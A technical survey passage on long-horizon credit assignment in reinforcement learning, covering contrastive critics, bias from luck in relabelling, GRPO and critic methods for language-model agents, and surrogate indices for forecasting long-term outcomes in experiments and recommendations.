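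### Sampling the future instead of discounting it

One contrastive method did well in the humanoid maze without any TD targets. Contrastive methods train a critic to tell states that came later in the same attempt from states taken elsewhere. An action scores highly for a goal if the goal is much more likely to follow that action than to turn up in general. According to *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the program draws the number of steps to the later state from a geometric distribution, looking ahead one step at a time and stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ.

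The discount factor therefore determines how often the critic is trained on distant states, whereas in ordinary training it determines how much distant rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the average draw is 100 steps ahead, and about one in 23,000 is more than 1,000 steps ahead. Ordinary discounting gives a reward 1,000 steps ahead the same weight, about 1/23,000. The end of the attempt cuts off the longest draws.

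### When critics without TD learning stitch

Like Monte Carlo methods, these critics learn from complete attempts, so in theory they cannot stitch. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), using a small grid where an agent carries boxes to marked squares.

In one test, agents trained to move boxes from one quarter of a grid to an adjacent quarter, then had to move them to the diagonal quarter. With one box, a TD agent did this almost perfectly, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. The TD agent's advantage shrank as the researchers added boxes, and with four boxes its success rate was zero. In the observed failures, the agent got stuck because it carried one box straight to the far quarter while the others were still in the first, which created an arrangement it had never seen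 in training.

In a second test, the agent trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. No recorded attempt had done that, but every position it would pass through was familiar from training. The contrastive method and one other Monte Carlo method did nearly as well as the TD agents. A larger critic network improved most methods and narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo did.

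These results are compatible with the failures that Ghugare and colleagues found, because the earlier study trained policies to imitate a fixed dataset, whereas the agents on the grid had critics and collected 500 million steps of their own. The grid is also small and has no randomness, so the results show that a network can sometimes stitch by treating similar situations alike, but give little idea of how well this would work in a large or noisy task.

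Another approach builds stitching into the network. If state 3 is one step from state 2 and state 4 is one step from state 3, then state 4 is at most two steps from state 2. A *quasimetric* network can output only distances that obey this rule. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, combined such a network with contrastive learning and improved on earlier contrastive methods in stitching tasks. But a quasimetric network made results worse on the box grid. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect this is because every route there is equally long in both directions, so the extra structure had nothing to represent.

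### Credit for good luck

Relabelling treats whatever happened as something the agent did, but in a random environment part of it was luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a game of three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble that loses on average, and it never pays exactly 1.

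Suppose 300 recorded attempts tried each action 100 times. There are 150 attempts with a return of 1, of which 100 took the safe action and 50 gambled and won. A policy trained on these records and asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble one time in three, and its average return is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. The losing gambles are in the data under a different label, so the policy does not use them when asked for an outcome of 1.

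Very little randomness is enough to cause this. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise. A policy asked for a return of 1 always picks the second, because only that action has ever produced a 1, and its average return is 0.1. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such policies and their returns change only gradually, in a technical sense, as an environment departs from determinism. This result helps little when the requested return occurs only by luck.

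HER makes a related mistake, although it uses TD learning. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable, which helps explain its success with simulated robots. They then added an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 states, this action reaches any particular goal 1 percent of the time. In the relabelled copies it reaches the goal every time, because the program chose the goal after seeing where the agent landed. If half the records are relabelled, the action appears to succeed about half the time, and HER learned to always choose it.

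Luck does less harm when the definition of success is fixed in advance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exactly imitating only the successful attempts never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that produced them, as long as success is a yes-or-no result. An agent that imitates lucky attempts "cannot re-create the luck", but a lucky action also fails often, so it appears less often among the successes. The method is cautious, though, so its gains can be small. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and the data tried them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, a hundredth of the possible gain.

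The guarantee no longer holds when the designer counts every return above some threshold as a success. In Russo's simulation, 99 options average 0.5 with widely varying results, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds made imitation work better, because the reliable option passed them most often. At very high thresholds, the volatile options passed more often, and the trained policy did worse than random choice. Relabelling goals also weakens the guarantee, because the data for one goal comes from attempts at many others. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) shows that this mixing can prevent the method from maximizing performance, and proposes a modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

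### Separating skill from luck

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, corrects the labels. It groups attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict the environment's random events, then labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the three-action game, attempts that took the same action form a group, so the winning gambles are labelled −2.5, and a policy asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action. The table compares each method's best average return with that of CQL, a TD method for fixed datasets. The maximum in each task is 1.

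| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes leaves a column open | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

TD learning solves the small game because it values a gamble at the average of all its results, including losses. Although this avoids the luck problem, TD learning still did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four. ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results vary with the grouping it produces. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) has the same aim, but conditions the policy only on the parts of the future that the agent controls.

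*USHER* (2022) reweights HER's relabelled samples to remove the bias, which raised success rates in a range of random environments. Blier and Ollivier also derived unbiased alternatives, but these have higher variance than HER and learn less efficiently in deterministic environments. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) also trains the policy on the fact that an attempt missed its original goal, which imitation discards. For the random jump, the misses are the useful part of the record, since 99 attempts in 100 miss.

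A critic can overrate an action when its success depended on conditions missing from the data. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an expert who walks through a corridor beside lava, moving forward only when the wind is favourable. The agent learns from recordings that do not show the wind. Nearly every recorded step forward led to the goal, so a contrastive critic rates stepping forward highly, and the trained agent walks into the lava when the wind turns. The paper's correction trains the critic on simulated futures that assume the worst about whatever the recordings do not determine. This improved success rates substantially, though a pessimistic agent may also pass up a short route that was safe.

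Researchers now apply relabelling to agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, where no simple rule identifies the goal a state achieves. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to work out which instruction a robot's failed attempt did satisfy. The method adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance. In *AgentHER* (2026), one language model writes a new user request that a failed attempt would have fulfilled, and a second accepts the request only if the record of the attempt supports every claim in it. This check can catch a false description, but it would pass an attempt that fulfilled the new request by luck.

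## Language-model agents graded on the final result

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so some of its first attempts at a problem often succeed. Its designers can then train it by grading only the final result. The model writes its reasoning and answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it finishes, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An agent works the same way, but between stretches of writing it uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. This approach spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes typical agent training as building on GRPO, the method behind R1.

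### How GRPO assigns credit

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, has no critic. The training program has the current model attempt the same problem several times, compares the results, and gives every token of an attempt the same credit:

credit = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of a group's eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting this average gives every token of a successful attempt +0.625 and every token of a failed one −0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.48, changes these values to +1.29 and −0.77. This scaling gives more weight to rare results.

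| Successes out of 8 | Credit in a success, unscaled | Credit in a failure, unscaled | Credit in a success, scaled | Credit in a failure, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) writes the update out token by token. For each token, the program computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the model as it is now divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. It then adjusts the model to increase

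J = average over attempts of [ average over tokens of min(ρ × credit, clip(ρ) × credit) ]

Here clip(ρ) keeps the ratio within a narrow band, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. Tao and colleagues used a band from 0.80 to 1.28.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, however long the solution is. This is equivalent to γ = 1, so the objective horizon covers the whole attempt. GRPO is also a form of Monte Carlo learning, because it compares each result only with the group average. That average estimates the chance of success from the start of the problem, and GRPO has no estimate for any later point.

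### The same credit for every step

Nothing within the attempt is cut off, so an early decision that raises the chance of success gets credit for it. Suppose a search agent opens the right document early in half of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 50 percent of the time while the others succeed 25 percent of the time. The overall success rate is 37.5 percent, so the true advantage of opening the document is 0.125. Its unscaled credit averages about 0.11 over many groups, slightly less because each attempt counts toward the average it is compared with. But in a single group where three of eight attempts succeed, the credit is either +0.625 or −0.375. About seventy attempts have to include the document before its average credit reaches twice its standard error.

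Training on the final result reinforces pointless searches in successful attempts and discourages useful ones in failed attempts. These errors average out over many groups, but in any single update they add up roughly like a random walk. If one decision alone determines the result, an attempt with 10,000 decisions has ten times the noise of one with 100, and the program needs about a hundred times as many attempts to reach the same precision. Dividing the update by the length of the attempt doesn't help, because it shrinks the useful part as much as the noise. Chengxi Taylor, president of the London company General Reasoning, puts this first among the difficulties of long tasks in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026).

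*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out another problem, which arises with difficult tasks. When all or none of the attempts in a group succeed, every attempt gets zero credit and the group adds nothing to the update. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The paper's training program therefore stores attempts with nonzero credit and updates the model only when it has collected enough of them. This avoids weak updates, but the model still has to produce the rare successes first.

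Designers also limit the length of an attempt. Tao and colleagues allowed 60 tool calls and 48,000 tokens, and an agent that has not answered by then cannot earn the reward for a correct answer, much as AlphaZero could not win a game that ran past the maximum length. Events after the grade don't affect the credit either. A code change that passes the tests earns 1 whether it works for years or fails the next month. A model may still learn goals that extend past the end of an attempt.

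### Why critics do poorly on reasoning

PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, was a common way to train language models before GRPO and, unlike GRPO, uses a critic. One reason to drop the critic is the memory it takes. *PVPO* (2025) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy, and *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the extra memory at 112 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters.

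The other reason is that these critics do little to identify the steps that matter. They are trained on real outcomes, because the program labels every point in an attempt with the attempt's final grade. Errors therefore can't accumulate along a chain of predictions, as they did in the combination lock. But since every point in an attempt has the same label, the critic has to learn from many different attempts which steps changed the chances of success.

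Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well a critic estimates the chance of success at each step of a solution in competition mathematics. They measured the true chance by having the model finish the solution 256 times from that step. The critic did well by the usual statistical measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the results. But when they gave it five possible next steps, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance by recognizing which problems are hard, which doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same solution. The critic also got worse toward the end of solutions, perhaps because later steps vary more and look less like its training data.

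Two years later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found much the same. They compared the chance of success at successive points in a solution. The critic got the direction of the change right 50 percent of the time early in training and 46 percent at the end. In one example, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its true chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's forecast rose by 0.04.

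The effect on credit depends on λ. At λ = 1, the setting in their analysis, a token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. If the solution with the false claim failed, a correct critic would give the claim −0.99 and the steps after it about 0, because the critic would by then predict failure. Steps before the claim would still get a large negative credit, even if they were all correct, because the critic had predicted likely success at that point. So even a perfect critic removes blame only from the steps after the mistake, unless the program lowers λ and relies more on the critic's predictions.

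TPPO's repair uses Bayes' rule. If the chance of success is 50 percent and the next token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the chance rises to 75 percent. On a logarithmic scale these updates add up, so the TPPO critic produces one number per token and the running total gives the forecast. It learns from the final grades alone, as before. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction of change right 52.7 percent of the time, against 50.7 percent for a standard critic with the same loss function. Models trained with it scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on mathematics benchmarks than models trained with ordinary PPO.

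Such a large gain from such a small improvement in direction is surprising. Small improvements may add up over thousands of tokens, or part of the gain may come from using a different loss function from ordinary PPO's.

Larger projects have used critics too. Wang and colleagues mention VAPO, a 2025 recipe for training on long chains of reasoning with a critic. Ross Taylor, who led reasoning research at Meta before running General Reasoning, told the same AI Engineer audience that the Meta team had also used PPO with a critic. The critic started as a copy of a model that already judged final answers well. Taylor said this gave Meta its best internal mathematics results at the time, though the team never published the work. The models did not learn to reconsider their own reasoning as R1 later did, which Taylor attributes to weaker base models, less computation and a limit of about 4,000 tokens.

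### Re-running from the middle

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, measures success from a given point by going back to that point and trying again, instead of training a network to predict it. The idea comes from the "vine" variant of a 2015 training algorithm. That variant needed an environment the program could reset to any earlier state, which few simulators allow. Resetting is easy with text because the program can feed the model the unfinished solution and let it continue.

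VinePPO splits a solution into steps and has the model complete the solution nine times from the start of each step. The fraction of correct completions is the value at that point, and each step's credit is the change in value from its start to its end. If three of nine completions are correct before a step and eight of nine after it, every token in the step gets 8/9 − 3/9 = +0.56. A step that doesn't change the chance of success gets zero credit on average, and most steps are like this. In one example from the paper, a single step contains the key insight, and the model always finishes correctly after writing it.

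VinePPO estimates the value of each point in a solution by running continuations to the end and grading the final results. With nine continuations, the estimate at a point with an even chance of success has a standard error of 0.17, so the credit for a single step is noisy but correct on average. The estimates became more accurate toward the end of a solution, while the learned critic's became less accurate.

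VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested on two mathematics datasets, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's on the small model and up to twice as long on the large one. But each round improved the model more, so VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the small model and two thirds on the large one. The two methods differed only in how they estimated value, and the researchers had tuned the shared settings for PPO. This is strong evidence that better credit assignment caused the gains, though it comes from fairly short solutions.

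The number of extra continuations grows with the number of steps, and each continuation from an early step is nearly as long as the whole task. Returning an agent to an earlier step may also require undoing its actions, and a program can't take back an email or a change to a live website. Even for plain text, the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that feeding the text back in can differ from resuming the original computation, so the estimate may describe a slightly different process. The values also depend on the current model's abilities. If a step opens a route to the answer that the model cannot yet follow, all nine continuations fail and the step gets no credit, much as KataGo's forecasts only covered games as KataGo played them.

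### Rewards for single steps

A *process reward model* is a separate network that scores each step of a solution. Its labels determine whether its scores reflect the final outcome. If people mark each step as correct or incorrect, the network predicts whether a step looks right. This is a short-range stand-in for solving the problem, but every step can be true without solving it. If a program gave a reward of 0.1 for each correct step and 1 for a correct answer, twenty true but useless steps would receive 2, twice the reward for the answer.

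Other researchers have tied the labels to the final result. According to a review by Tao and colleagues, a 2024 method by Setlur and colleagues defines a step's reward as the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer, much as RUDDER rewards changes in a forecast. Under this definition the twenty useless steps get no reward. Math-Shepherd, from 2024, estimates the value of each step by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, and trains a network on those values. The network can then score new solutions without running continuations, which saves computation. But the labels estimate each step's value for the model that produced the continuations, so they go out of date as the policy improves. Tao and colleagues also warn that the scores of trained reward models can drift away from whether the final answer is correct.

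### TRACE: how predictable the answer has become

TRACE is for training search agents, which answer a question by searching, opening documents and finding passages in them. After each tool call, it gives the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the starting model and computes the probability that copy assigns to the known correct answer. A useful document raises this probability. TRACE needs neither a trained critic nor extra continuations.

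The program takes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, which is zero when the answer is certain and more negative the less likely it is. The *gap* is this value's distance from zero, plus 0.1. The credit for a tool call is the logarithm of the ratio of the gap before the call to the gap after it, so halving the gap always gives a credit of 0.69. Tao and colleagues chose this ratio because shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the correct answer nearly certain, while shrinking it from 5.1 to 5.0 barely matters.

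A search often returns only a list of documents, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. The program therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credit of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In this invented example, an agent makes four calls and then answers incorrectly.

| Tool call | Gap after the call | Change in score | Credit with look-ahead |
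|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | | |
| 1. Search | 4.0 | 0 | +0.41 |
| 2. Open a useful document | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.33 |
| 3. Open another | 1.0 | +0.69 | +0.08 |
| 4. Open a misleading page | 2.0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The changes in score add up to 0.69, the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't raise its total by adding pointless calls. The look-ahead slightly weakens this guarantee, but it credits the opening search for the documents it led to. Near the end of an attempt, the program also adds a share of the GRPO credit to each call.

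Finally, the program adds each call's credit to the ordinary GRPO credit, which is −0.77 for a failed attempt in a group with three successes. The paper lists a weight of 0.2 for the per-call credit, which leaves the useful search at −0.69. In a sweep with the smaller model, accuracy peaked at a weight of 3 and fell at higher weights, where the frozen model's scores began to outweigh correctness. At a weight of 3, the search would get +0.45, so the weight determines whether a failed attempt can reinforce its own good steps.

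The table shows the percentage of questions that each of two models answered correctly. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. The average covers BrowseComp-Plus and three benchmarks that use the live web.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, average of four | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
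| 30 billion, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| 30 billion, average of four | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO alone accounts for about four fifths of the improvement for both models, so grading only the final result taught agents a good deal about tasks with dozens of steps. The finer credit from TRACE improved results further. It also made the agent lengthen its searches faster early on than the agent with GRPO did.

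TRACE's predictor uses the correct answer and a fixed model to measure how much evidence the transcript contains. It does not predict whether the agent will give that answer. An agent could collect the evidence and misread it, or raise the predictor's score by putting a lucky guess into a search query. TRACE's look-ahead stops after three calls, so it gives a search no credit for a document the agent opens ten calls later, although GRPO still applies the final grade to that search. Lengthening the look-ahead is not an easy fix, since the longest setting Tao and colleagues tried scored 28.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, below plain GRPO.

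TRACE also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work unmodified for an agent that has to change several files of code, where the probability of one particular solution is a poor measure of progress. Such work can be hard to grade even when it is finished. Developers grade some of it with rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria. In an interview with the newsletter Interconnects, Ross Taylor called rubrics a driving force behind projects like DeepResearch.

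### Will critics come back?

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked the OpenAI co-founder what in machine learning corresponds to human emotions. Sutskever answered that it was some kind of value function, but added that value functions "don't play a very prominent role" in current work. He described the usual method as grading a solution after thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions and applying the score to all of them, so there is "no learning at all until you come up with the proposed solution." He said OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were "ostensibly" done this way; outsiders know less about how OpenAI trains its models than about GRPO.

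Sutskever argued for value functions much as Sutton did, starting with the example of losing a chess piece, and extended the argument to reasoning. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem and finds it unpromising, a value function could provide a signal then, which training could apply to the decision to start down that path. At λ = 0.95, almost none of that signal would directly reach a decision a thousand steps earlier. Either λ has to be very close to 1, or the critic has to learn over many attempts to lower its forecast as soon as the model chooses the approach.

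Patel raised an objection from the DeepSeek-R1 paper, that a network may struggle to learn the value of an intermediate point because there are so many possible paths. He added that a programmer may start with a wrong idea and correct it later. Sutskever replied that this sounded like "such lack of faith in deep learning", and said he fully expected value functions to be used. Measurements so far favour the objection, since critics in 2026 were still near chance at telling which steps helped. The gains from TPPO's modified critic suggest that critics can be improved.

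Sutskever later made the more modest claim that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. That is right in theory, but a long task may take a hundred times as many attempts without one.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who created PPO, has also discussed why value functions are unpopular, according to daily.dev's summary of an interview with him. A second summary, TeamDay's *John Schulman*, reports that he expects them to return as tasks get longer.

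Chengxi Taylor gave a practical reason to train language-model agents with a critic. If a company keeps its chips training while other attempts are still running, those attempts come from an older version of the model. In General Reasoning's experience, a lag of up to eight updates is usually fine, but if an attempt takes weeks, the lag becomes too large and the chips have to wait. OpenAI solved a similar problem with Dota 2 by cutting matches into segments and letting a critic predict the rest. Taylor proposes the same solution for language models and accepts that any bias in the critic will enter the training signal.

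Taylor thinks there are obstacles besides credit assignment. General Reasoning had leading models build forecasting systems and bet on a simulated season of English football, starting with £100,000, and all of them lost money on average. Taylor blames the losses partly on training tasks that require a specific fix with one or two acceptable solutions, which give models little practice with open-ended work.

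Tasks that last for weeks also produce more text than a model can read at once. The agent has to summarize its work periodically and continue from the summary, and Taylor considers critics well suited to this. But a critic that reads only the summary will miss anything the agent left out, such as damage done in the first week.

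## Short-term measures used to predict long-term outcomes

When a system learns while people use it, the outcome that matters may come months or years after an action, which can be a longer wait than in a task that takes an agent weeks. A streaming service wants to know whether a listener will still enjoy a recommended podcast in two months, and a job-training office wants to know whether its clients will be working in nine years. Both have to make thousands of similar choices in the meantime, so they forecast the late outcome from early measures and choose the action with the best forecast. Such a system may act on a forecast for years before anyone checks it, whereas in the key-to-door task each episode soon ended and supplied the real result to compare with the forecast.

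### The surrogate index

In medical research, a *surrogate* is an early measure that stands in for a later outcome, as tumour size can for survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one forecast and set out the conditions under which it gives the right answer.

Their method needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment and shows who received a treatment and what happened to them early on, but not the late outcome. The other shows the early measures and the late outcome for a different group of people, but not who received the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

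1. In the second set, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from background facts such as age. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Compute the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

With a linear model and one early measure, estimating the long-term effect takes one multiplication. If a program raises first-year employment by 10 points, and each point is associated with 0.4 points of later employment, the estimated long-term effect is 4 points.

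Assigning the treatment at random makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the forecast needs two further conditions. *Surrogacy* requires that, among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the late outcome. The treatment must therefore affect the late outcome only through the early measures. *Comparability* requires that the relationship between the early measures and the late outcome is the same in both sets of records. In reinforcement learning terms, the index is a value function and the early measures are its state. In the five-state example, the critic that could not tell state 4 from the dead end violated surrogacy because its inputs left out what the action had changed.

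Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The Riverside experiment had 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Over that time the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results, fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in three other places, and used it to estimate the Riverside effect from the first few quarters of Riverside data.

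| Quarters of Riverside data | Effect over those quarters alone | Index's estimate for all 36 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so the gains came early and then shrank. Anyone who assumed the gains of the first six quarters would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years before the study ended.

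The task was a little easier than it looks because the outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, and the six observed quarters already accounted for about 2 of the 6.4 points. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, and an estimate from three would have been a third too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that researchers have checked against actual long-term results.

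They could also test the two conditions, because they had the late outcomes. Surrogacy clearly failed with one quarter of data, when being in the program still predicted 5.2 points of employment that the early measures didn't explain. With six quarters, the unexplained part was 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early records. This did little harm because a gap that affects both groups equally disappears when one average is subtracted from the other.

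A decision-maker who is still waiting for the long-term outcome cannot run these tests, and the two incomplete sets of records cannot show whether the conditions hold. Without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could have concluded from their six quarters of data only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

### Ten percent more clicks

Suppose a news app tests a new way of ranking stories. Under the old ranking, people click on 20 stories in their first week, and 60 percent of them still use the app a year later. In past records, each extra first-week click goes with one more percentage point of one-year retention, so the app forecasts retention as 40 plus the number of clicks. The new ranking favours stories with exaggerated headlines. It raises first-week clicks by 10 percent, to 22, and the two extra clicks raise retention by 2 points, as forecast. But the headlines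 also reduce readers' trust, which the app doesn't measure, and this lowers retention by 5 points.

| Ranking | First-week clicks | Forecast retention | Actual retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| New | 22 | 62% | 57% |

An app that follows the forecast picks the new ranking and loses three more users in every hundred. The forecast looks a full year ahead without discounting, and it correctly includes the ranking's effect through clicks but misses its effect through trust. A five-year forecast based on the same clicks would also miss the effect through trust. Adding a second early measure that falls when trust does, such as how long people stay on a story, would reduce the error. Athey and colleagues make this point about clickbait advertisements, where time spent on the seller's website helps to correct a forecast of purchases based on clicks.

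A forecast of retention based on clicks can be wrong even when a change affects retention only through clicks. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that raises engagement among people who were never going to leave and lowers it among people who were close to leaving. Suppose 90 percent of users are loyal, click 12 percent more after the change, and stay 99 percent of the time either way. The other 10 percent click 8 percent less, and their retention falls from 50 to 40 percent. If both groups clicked equally often before, average clicks rise by 10 percent while overall retention falls from 94.1 to 93.1 percent. A forecast based on average clicks misses this loss because it doesn't account for how close each person was to leaving. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses the general problem of an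 unobserved factor that affects both the early measures and the late outcome.

Online platforms have seen short-term effects reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples, after a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the rankings of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts appearing on their screens. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time fell by 0.5 percent in the first three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months.

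Most participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare and happened mostly with changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefits of running more experiments with short tests outweigh the loss of reliability. But a two-month follow-up could easily miss a reversal like Facebook's, which was not yet visible after one month. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies run long experiments on only a few changes.

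### Podcasts that people come back to

A forecast can also be used to choose actions. The 2020 paper *Targeting for long-term outcomes* used one to choose discounts for Boston Globe subscribers. It found that after the first month, the forecast's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing discounts to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy.

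Spotify took a similar approach to podcasts. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, start from the observation that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stay with. Spotify's earlier system recommended the show with the highest chance of a first listen. The new one uses

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of return days in the next 60)

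A show with a 10 percent chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days scores 0.3. A show with a 5 percent chance and 11 return days scores 0.6, so the new system recommends it, while the old one would have recommended the first. The new system forecasts return days using data from people who discovered each show more than 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app. It does not discount return days within the 60 days. Two earlier recommenders that the paper cites used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which give effective horizons of about 2 and 10 recommendations.

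At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues predicted only a user's future listening to the recommended show, rather than training a general critic to predict everything the user would do in the app. They compare the general approach to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health, because a single recommendation has a tiny effect amid a lot of noise. In their offline experiments, the narrower prediction cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. It assumes that recommending one show does not affect listening to others. It also assumes the surrogacy condition, which here means that a recommendation affects later listening to a show only by getting the user to listen to it now.

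In the first experiment, each user saw one recommendation on the home screen during a test week, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. Among users for whom the systems chose different shows, the long-term system produced fewer first listens but 81 percent more minutes and 32 percent more active days with the recommended show. Its forecasts of return days were almost perfectly calibrated, which supports the surrogacy assumption. A nine-week experiment then changed the order of a whole row of recommendations. In the eighth week, users' total podcast listening was 1.7 percent higher than in the control group. This figure is smaller because it includes everything they listened to, but it matters more for the first assumption because the total would not have risen if the recommended shows had merely replaced other podcasts.

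The system still cannot count a five-year habit as more valuable than one that ends on day 61. It also counts days of listening, so a show that people enjoy once a month is likely to score lower than one they play every morning.

### Updating the forecast as days go by

A new show has no 60-day results, so Spotify's system had to give every new show the same forecast. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) solved this by having the system learn from incomplete listening records. A *bandit* is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks among options and gets results only for the ones it picks.

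Their method starts with an estimate, based on earlier shows, of how a typical show does over 60 days and how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. It updates that estimate with each new day of listening. As a simplified example, suppose a quarter of shows bring listeners back on 12 days on average, and the rest on 4. In the first week, 40 percent of listeners return to a show of the better kind and 20 percent to the others. The initial forecast for a new show is 6 days. If 4 of its first 10 listeners return within the week, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is one of the better shows from 25 to 49 percent, so after one week the forecast for the full 60 days rises to 7.9 days.

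Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward their method can lose by recommending the wrong shows. Using incomplete records multiplies this limit by e^(−I), where I is the amount of information those records add about a show's true long-term value. If early listening adds no information, I is 0 and the method is no better than waiting for complete records. If I is 1, the limit is 37 percent of its size when I is 0.

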